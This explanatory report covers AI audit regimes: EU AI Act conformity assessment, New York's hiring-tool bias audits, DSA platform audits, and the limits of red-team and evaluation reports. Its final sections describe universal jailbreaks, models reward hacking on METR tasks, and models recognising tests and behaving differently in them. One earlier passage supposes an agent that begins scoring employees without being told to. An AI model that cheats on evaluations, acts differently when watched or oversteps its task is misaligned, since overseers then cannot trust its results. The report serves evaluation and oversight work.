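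If no harmonised standard or substitute specification is available when the rules start to apply, a company selling face recognition will need a notified body to assess its system. A company selling CV-ranking software will still assess its own product, but it will have to work out what counts as appropriate accuracy.

### What notified bodies can miss

Notified bodies have assessed medical devices for decades, and their best-known failure involved the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland had approved and monitored PIP's quality system, but it was the French regulator that uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had fitted the implants in hundreds of thousands of women worldwide.

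According to the Court of Justice of the EU in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. During that period it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence from the inspectors. The claimant argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved silicone for the implants it sold.

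The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but that they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. An inspector who sees only what the manufacturer has prepared may never come across such evidence. A Paris appeal court nonetheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

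The EU began changing the rules before either judgment. In 2013 the Commission tightened the supervision of notified bodies and recommended unannounced audits. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made these audits compulsory at least once every five years and required the notified body to test a sample of devices, or of material from the production process, against the technical documentation. Inspectors following those rules at PIP would have had a good chance of finding the wrong gel.

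PIP is a single case of deliberate fraud, so we cannot infer from it how often notified bodies miss faults. The missing check was a comparison between the approved product and the one customers received. For software, an equivalent would be to compare, without warning, the version running at a customer's site with the version in the file. AI in medical devices will benefit from the reformed rules, since it follows the procedure in medical-device law. The AI Act's own procedure in Annex VII provides for periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced, and the notified body decides whether to run tests during them. Providers under internal control have no notified body to audit them.

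### When a change requires a new assessment

Unlike a surgical implant, software may change every week after it is in use. The Act therefore treats a system as new, and requires a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". According to Schnurr, this is a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties.

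Schnurr applies the definition to a retailer that buys a program to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The human resources department then starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video interviews. Together, these changes are very likely a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the program to all its job openings, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score an applicant needs to make the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Any of these could change who gets an interview, and Schnurr finds no clear line in the Act between routine maintenance and substantial modification.

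Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance do not require a new assessment, even in a system that continues to learn from use. This lets a hospital receive improvements without waiting for a new certificate each time. It also gives providers a reason to describe planned changes broadly in the first assessment, which Schnurr calls a strategic choice. A notified body could object to an overly broad description, but under internal control only the provider can object beforehand.

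An update that is harmless in one system can also cause trouble in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one program to estimate the risk of surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to raise the alarm if a patient deteriorates afterwards. The second program sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first one's risk scores. When the first vendor recalibrates its program to be more accurate for elderly patients, the scores shift, and the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm program hasn't changed. Each vendor's assessment may still be correct, but nobody has assessed how the two programs work together.

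Schnurr warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their products to avoid a new assessment. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would all benefit from a narrow definition. The concern is still reasonable, because leaving a system unpatched can be more dangerous than applying a patch that hasn't been assessed. Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing the combined effect of small updates to prevent them from adding up to a different product.

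### Why general-purpose agents fit badly

The rules on modification compare a system with the purpose for which its provider assessed it. A general-purpose agent, which an office might use to answer email, book travel and analyse spreadsheets, often has no such assessment, since its provider may never have classified it as high-risk.

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes them, and the system is high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, and the draft was open to comments until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission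 publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

On this reading, a company that advertises an agent for "any office task" would have to assess it for hiring, credit decisions, exam marking and more, and it probably could not declare one accuracy figure for all of them. Most providers would presumably exclude high-risk uses clearly in all their materials, which would leave customers who want those uses to assess the agent themselves.

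Suppose the retailer licenses such an agent for its staff, and a manager asks it to deal with the applications for a warehouse job. The agent reads the CVs, ranks the applicants and rejects the bottom half. The retailer may now be the provider of a high-risk system without knowing it, and would have to carry out a conformity assessment. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help companies in this position with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. If the provider did specify this, the retailer would have to assess the agent without the provider's files.

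In that example, a manager gave an instruction about job applications, but Schnurr also considers an agent that enters a high-risk area in pursuit of a broader goal, when nobody has decided to use it there. An agent told to cut staffing costs might start scoring employees without being told to. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changes of purpose is "not well-suited" to such systems because it assumes that somebody makes a deliberate choice, and asks the Commission to clarify who is responsible. Until it does, an assessor can check the provider's stated purpose for an agent and its default tools and permissions, but the agent's actual purpose may depend on instructions it receives later.

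### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, on which such agents run. These rules do not require a conformity assessment or a notified body. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must evaluate them and reduce the risks. They can show how they do so by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and a recital to the Omnibus confirms that doing so does not confer a presumption of conformity.

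Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that meets the Code's conditions. It can also skip it if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

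After release, signatories should also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The last version helps evaluators find out what the model could do if somebody removed or bypassed its protections. A notified body under Annex VII does not routinely get this access.

These outside evaluators supply evidence about a model, while the provider decides whether the overall risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists "risk assurance", a checking role within the company, among four responsibilities that the Code requires a provider to allocate. The other three are overseeing risks, owning them, and supporting and monitoring their management. Neither the outside evaluators nor the internal assurance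 staff have to examine what happens when a retailer connects the model to its payment system.

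## What happened where the law already required audits of algorithms?

Two laws have produced enough compulsory audits for researchers to compare. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission bias audits of certain hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year, and they published the first reports in late 2024. The AI Act's conformity assessments are still to come, so these two laws offer some of the best evidence on how companies and auditors respond to compulsory audits.

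There is more evidence about the quality of the audits than about their effects. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) concludes that researchers cannot know whether New York's law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

### The impact ratio

Local Law 144 applies to employers who use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in New York City. They must have an independent auditor examine the software every year, post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates that they use the software. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

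The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20 and 15 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 15 / 20 = 0.75.

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.3 complies with the law and can keep using the tool, though it may still be liable under other discrimination laws.

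The ratio also doesn't measure how well a tool identifies qualified applicants. A tool that picked applicants at random would score about 1, the best possible result. A tool could also score about 1 while unfairly rejecting the best-qualified women, if it advanced the same number of less-qualified women in their place.

Many tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men, women advance at a quarter of the men's rate. Employers set different cut-offs, as *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out, so a comparison at the median may not reflect what happens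 to real applicants.

Local Law 144 does not require auditors to examine age or disability. Yet the first case of algorithmic hiring bias that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled, in 2023, was about age. Wright and colleagues describe the system in that case as automatically screening out all older applicants.

### The data behind the ratios

How informative an impact ratio is depends on the data used to calculate it. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of how the tool had treated real applicants. Sixteen per cent used test data, which the law permits when there are too few historical records. The type of data was unclear in the rest.

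At least one auditor generated applicants' test scores with a random-number function, so the resulting ratio reflects that function and has no clear connection to the hiring tool. In another audit, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Historical data have their own problems, because auditors may pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Imagine two employers with opposite biases:

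| | Men advanced | Women advanced | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 0.5 (women) |
| Employer B | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.5 (men) |
| Both, pooled | 45 of 200 | 45 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both employers could post the pooled result, and neither would look biased. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found that different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted reports with identical figures, probably drawn from the same analyses. The law may well allow this, but a JetBlue applicant learns little about JetBlue from shared figures.

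Auditors leave applicants who did not state their race or sex out of the ratios, and 83 per cent of the audits had such applicants. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women advanced, so that the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 500 applicants did not give their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 180 out of 1,500, or 12 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. If the tool instead advanced them all, the ratio would rise above 2.

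Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent, still enough to cast doubt on many of the favourable results.

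The law did make some unflattering results public. Fifty-three per cent of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier count by Wright and colleagues looks much better, with 96 per cent of 386 ratios above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio places it among the 53 per cent.

Some companies presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases," but the public version of the audit did not report how many applicants were in each group.

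### Employers decide whether the law applies

An employer needs an audit only if its software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If the retailer with the CV-ranking program hired in New York, it could tell recruiters to give the ranking and the interview equal weight and conclude that it needed no audit, even though a competitor with the same program might need one.

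The drafters chose this definition deliberately. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on an analysis of public comments on the rules and interviews with 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors. Vendors had lobbied for a narrower definition. The drafters kept the "substantially assist" test, although civil society groups wanted it removed because they expected employers to use it to exempt themselves.

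In the law's first months, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no such software, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that theirs fell outside the definition. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. They therefore cannot calculate the rate of non-compliance from the share of employers that visibly comply.

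Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. By the paper's calculation, the fine for one continuing violation is at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help the people bringing it. No federal agency has promised to protect employers who publish. An employer that dislikes its audit result could therefore decide that posting it is riskier than withholding it. Wright and colleagues suspect that this discretion helps explain why the published ratios were so favourable.

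The audit itself also leaves room for discretion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an auditor may leave out certain historical data, such as particular time periods, if the report discloses this. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results." Another described a client that had no data on its applicants' sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about evenly split. The rules prohibit auditors from using inferred demographic data, but interviewees said the practice persisted.

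### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's 311 hotline to complain about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

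The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not confirmed these potential violations. Still, differences in judgement alone do not easily explain the gap, since the department had not used its own formal procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

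All 32 companies in this review had published something, so it could not reveal which employers should have published an audit but had not. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely attempted it.

In its defence, the department cited limited resources, which is fair, and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second point is weak because most of the test complaints never reached the department and employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The department would probably have seen little evidence even if non-compliance had been common.

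The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including stronger reviews of bias audits and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement to follow. They work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits, and would gain from such enforcement.

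Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money, more staff and a new research division. Levine has made algorithmic decisions an early priority, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. But Levine is also pursuing personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so the department will have to divide its attention between these and hiring audits.

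### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem with coverage because a platform cannot decide for itself that it is exempt. The European Commission designates the services that need a yearly audit, among them YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The audits cover many duties, from handling reports of illegal content to restricting advertising aimed at children. Under Articles 34 and 35, the platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks," such as threats to elections, public health or fundamental rights.

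Article 37 of the Act requires platforms to give auditors access to all relevant data and premises and to answer their questions. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that auditors must have "a reasonable level of assurance" in their assessment of compliance, the stronger of the two usual levels. Large accountancy firms do much of the auditing. In the first round, EY audited Meta and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026).

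The auditors appeared strict. In the first round, they gave negative reports to 18 of the 19 services, according to van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank (2024) of KPMG. The exception was Wikipedia. In the second round, published in late 2025, they gave negative opinions to 19 of the 23 services in scope, according to *Compact* (2026), a KPMG magazine.

The opinions on individual duties were much milder. Auditors give a separate opinion on each duty, and a service can get a negative report overall for failing only a few. KPMG (2026) counted these separate opinions for both rounds:

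| Opinion on a single duty | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG calls this a steady improvement, and the platforms may well have fixed faults that the first auditors found. But four services were new in the second round, and auditors may have changed how they interpreted the law, so the figures alone are not enough to tell how much the platforms improved.

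Only X received negative opinions on systemic risk in the first round, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), published by a research project at the University of Amsterdam. Auditors also issued four disclaimers, in which they declined to give an opinion, for providers that the Commission was already investigating for possible breaches of their systemic risk duties. It is understandable that an auditor would not want to anticipate the Commission's decision, but readers got no conclusion about some of the platforms that worried the regulator most.

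### What the platform auditors tested

Auditors gave few negative opinions on systemic risk, but they did not measure the risks. According to the DSA Observatory, they checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks, whether each risk was linked to a measure against it, and whether the paperwork broadly matched the Act's formal requirements. A platform could pass all three checks with measures that do not work, so the low number of negative opinions is not reassuring.

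The first-round auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general standard for assurance work outside financial statements. Under this standard, auditors have five main ways to gather evidence: inspecting records or samples of code, watching someone perform a procedure, asking questions, getting confirmation from third parties, and repeating a procedure themselves. Solarova and colleagues argue that these methods suit accounts and approval workflows, where a control that works now will usually keep working. But a recommender system, which chooses what each user sees next, responds to its users and can behave differently for each of them.

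Under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors examined YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on recommender systems, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data. A comparison of these audits showed that the auditors used inconsistent methods for the same duties and often showed little technical depth. The Act sets no specific threshold for how much evidence is enough, and the rules for auditors require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable.

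Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors also simulate users. To check the ban on targeting minors with ads based on profiling, for example, an auditor could open accounts posing as 15-year-olds, have some watch football videos and others make-up tutorials, and compare the ads. If the football accounts get ads for boots and the others get ads for lipstick, the platform would have to explain the difference, even if its policy forbids such targeting. The result can depend on details such as session length, so auditors would have to justify and report their choices.

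Such tests can also expose false information from the platform. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok displayed explanations would have missed the false ones.

Vague legal duties make the auditor's work harder. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms on the duty to let users declare commercial content, such as influencers' product advertisements. All eight platforms passed, although their auditors appeared to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises auditors more generally for their reluctance to interpret the law, and notes that some benchmarks in the reports came from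 the platforms. ISO 42001 auditors also work from objectives set by the client, but a platform audit is supposed to establish whether the client obeys the law.

### What better enforcement could not fix

Better enforcement would have solved only part of the problem with New York's law. It would have caught many of the 17 potential violations, since the Comptroller's staff found them among companies that had already published their audits. It could also have reached some employers that should have commissioned an audit and had not. But Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the problems they found to companies breaking the rules. Pooled data, missing applicants and comparisons at the median can all appear in a lawful audit. A lawful audit can also report a very low impact ratio, and the company has no obligation to do anything about it. These weaknesses come from the law's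 audit criterion, so better enforcement would not fix them.

The gaps in New York's coverage arise because employers decide for themselves whether their tools are in scope. The European approach works better here. When the second round of platform audits came out, *Compact* listed the two services whose reports were missing, Temu and XNXX. Nobody can make such a list for New York because outsiders don't know which employers needed an audit. A compulsory public register of hiring tools would help if employers had to enter every tool, not only those they judge to be in scope.

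Europe's difficulty lies more in the criterion auditors apply. Solarova and colleagues accept that stricter, more rigid standards could fit some platforms badly and soon fall behind the technology. That is a good reason not to prescribe every test in law, but a weaker reason to let auditors pass a platform without any testing of how its algorithms behave.

Some auditors defend New York's law as a first attempt. One compared it to the first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but makes the later ones possible. Others told Groves and colleagues that the audits had led clients to document their systems and adopt wider safeguards, and that some clients had handed over all their data once early results pointed to a problem. These auditors sell such services, so they have an interest in reporting benefits, but they criticised the law's loopholes just as readily. Groves and colleagues credit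 the law with modest successes but conclude that it failed to protect job applicants.

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut's new law, unlike New York's, requires employers to disclose their hiring tools but not to audit them for bias. The law, which takes effect for these tools in October 2027, lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives Connecticut employers some reason to test their software thoroughly, whereas employers in New York may fear what a published audit will reveal. But Connecticut employers do not have to publish their results, so applicants may learn of them only by going to court.

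## What can a red-team or evaluation report establish?

New York's bias auditors worked mainly from records, and the first platform auditors mostly compared documents with legal requirements. Red-teamers and evaluators instead run the system and record what it does, so their reports contain direct evidence about behaviour. A single recorded failure shows that a system can fail in that way, but a test that finds no failures is often much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

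### From threat model to published result

A red-team exercise starts with a threat model, a description of who could cause harm, how, and with what resources. The threat model for the retailer's refund agent might describe a customer with image-editing software and a few free hours. The threat model for one of the most capable models might describe a trained biologist who wants to make a weapon.

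Evaluators then choose tasks that stand in for the hardest part of that route. The choice is easy to get wrong, because a model with good general knowledge of microbiology can score well on a biology test without being much help to an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that an outside assessor check whether questions about laboratory protocols represent the step that stops most people from making a biological weapon. Developers in the Forum typically first test what the model can do. If it crosses a danger threshold, they add safeguards and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

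Testing is laborious, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it expects an agent to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes. METR's staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness and fix any faults that would cause failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, for a total of about 1,000 runs, with limits on time and on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Software and staff flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several people review those runs before METR finalizes the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

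The published report reduces all these transcripts to a few numbers and conclusions. To interpret them, a reader has to know what kind of claim the evaluators were testing.

### Capability, safeguards and comparison

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds of claim and recommends a different test setup for each.

A capability claim is about what a system can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. Evaluators should give the system the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would have. Otherwise, a low score may only show that the evaluators set up the test badly.

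A safeguard claim concerns how well a system's safeguards hold against a particular kind of attacker, so the test has to match that attacker's skill and effort. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, and built a harness to apply it automatically. Testers who only typed harmful questions one at a time could have concluded that the safeguards were sound.

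AISI also measures a safeguard's strength by how much effort an attack takes. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Few criminals are as skilled as these experts, but a few hours of expert work is still a low barrier for a well-funded group.

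A comparison claim is about which of two systems does better under the same conditions. To test one, evaluators should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, even if this keeps both systems below their best. In one set of cyber tests, AISI limited agents to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate their time horizons. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what the models can do, so the resulting figures are useful for ranking models but misleading as estimates of the most a model could do.

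Even a fair comparison can hide a difference if the test is too easy. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as the older o1. In that version of the test, the model had to pick one correct answer. When the test's maker, SecureBio, later asked both models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 only 35, according to Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

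### What zero failures supports

Suppose an evaluator tests the refund agent in 300 conversations and the agent never pays a fraudulent claim. If the agent's true probability of failure in each conversation is *p* and the conversations are independent, it passes *n* conversations in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The evaluator wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean result would be surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound, at 95 per cent confidence, of

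*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 300, this is 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*.

Finding no failures in 300 conversations doesn't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 failures a day for an agent that handles 100,000 conversations daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero.

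| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures the bound allows in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

Whether an upper bound on the failure rate is low enough depends on the harm. A retailer might accept a 1 per cent rate of clumsy apologies, but not a 1 per cent rate of £5,000 mistakes. To rule out more than about one failure a day, the evaluator would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

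The bound also applies to a single attempt, and a fraudster can try again. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a fraudster who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Real attempts are rarely independent, so the chance may be higher if the fraudster learns from each refusal, or lower if they keep sending the same forged receipt.

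OpenAI suggests that evaluators also consider the expected cost of each success, which is often more informative than the success rate. If an attempt on the refund agent costs 20p and one in 100 works, a thief would spend £20 on average to get a fraudulent £5,000 refund, so the attack would still be worthwhile.

### When the tests do not resemble use

The calculation assumes that the evaluator drew the test conversations at random from the kind the system will handle in use. Suppose 2 per cent of the retailer's real customers send forged receipts, and the agent accepts half of the forgeries. It then fails in 1 per cent of all conversations, or 1,000 times a day. If the evaluator's test set contains no forged receipts, the agent could complete a million test conversations without a failure. The formula would then put the failure rate below 0.0003 per cent, when the true rate is more than 3,000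 times that. More tests without forged receipts would lower the bound further and make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

The trials may not be independent either. An evaluator might reach 300 by writing ten scenarios and wording each one 30 ways. If the agent handles one wording of a scenario, it will probably handle most of the others, so in the worst case the 300 trials are equivalent to ten, and the bound for ten clean trials is 26 per cent.

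The formula also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. Evaluators often use another AI model to grade the transcripts because people can't read them all. If the grader misses half the failures, the true bound is 2 per cent instead of 1.

The formula doesn't apply to red-teaming, because red-teamers look for weak points instead of sampling ordinary conversations. A clean result from a skilled team can be stronger evidence than one from 300 random conversations, since its attacks are much harder to withstand than ordinary use, but it can be weaker if nobody on the team thought of the attack that works. A reader can judge which is more likely only if the report describes who the red-teamers were, how long they had and what they tried.

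### How budget and harness change the score

An agent that works on a task for longer can plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. OpenAI notes in its playbook that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent in AISI's tests on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the best score was a lower bound on what the models could do.

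A small token budget can make a dangerous ability look absent. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have reported that none could do it. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. This horizon required success 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR usually uses.

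The effect of more computation varies by subject. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with computing budgets far above the usual ones. Scores in mathematics and on command-line agent tasks kept rising well past the usual budgets, but AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on a set of medical questions. More computation seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

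Whether the model gets feedback on its answers also matters. In one condition, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right and let it keep trying. In the other, they only acknowledged receiving each answer. Which condition is realistic depends on the threat model. A hacker usually knows when a break-in has worked, but a patient who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis may never find out that the diagnosis was wrong.

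Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so a test with a fixed budget can make progress look slower than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets and comparing models only at the same budget. This is expensive, so evaluators can run the hardest tasks only a few times. AISI says its samples were large enough to show that budget matters but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

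The harness can have as large an effect as the budget. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it. If the retailer's agent has a simple harness and stops after 50,000 tokens, a test with a much better harness will overstate what the agent can do in the shop, though it will be a better guide to what a thief could do with the same model at home.

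### Cheating and other distortions

Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for instance by finding the answers in the test environment. Evaluators call this reward hacking. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking.

The problem was worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its standard harness. In a report on the model, METR (2026) gave three estimates from the same runs:

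| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is sensible, but a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving those runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals at software and research tasks. It based this mainly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so the conclusion depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

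OpenAI lists several other distortions. A model may look less capable than it is if it refuses dangerous tasks, and more capable if the questions were in its training data or it can look up the answers online. Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing, and in others correct answers are marked wrong. Evaluators can find most of these faults by reading a sample of transcripts, but a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether they did.

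### Models that recognise a test

Models are getting better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. All 12 did much better than chance, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company.

Evaluators often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none proves little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes an AISI evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time, up from 12.5 per cent for its predecessor. Yet it mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3 per cent of the time, down from 11 per cent. Some auditors also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, which requires white-box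 access.

A model that detects a test may behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real is at stake. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially.

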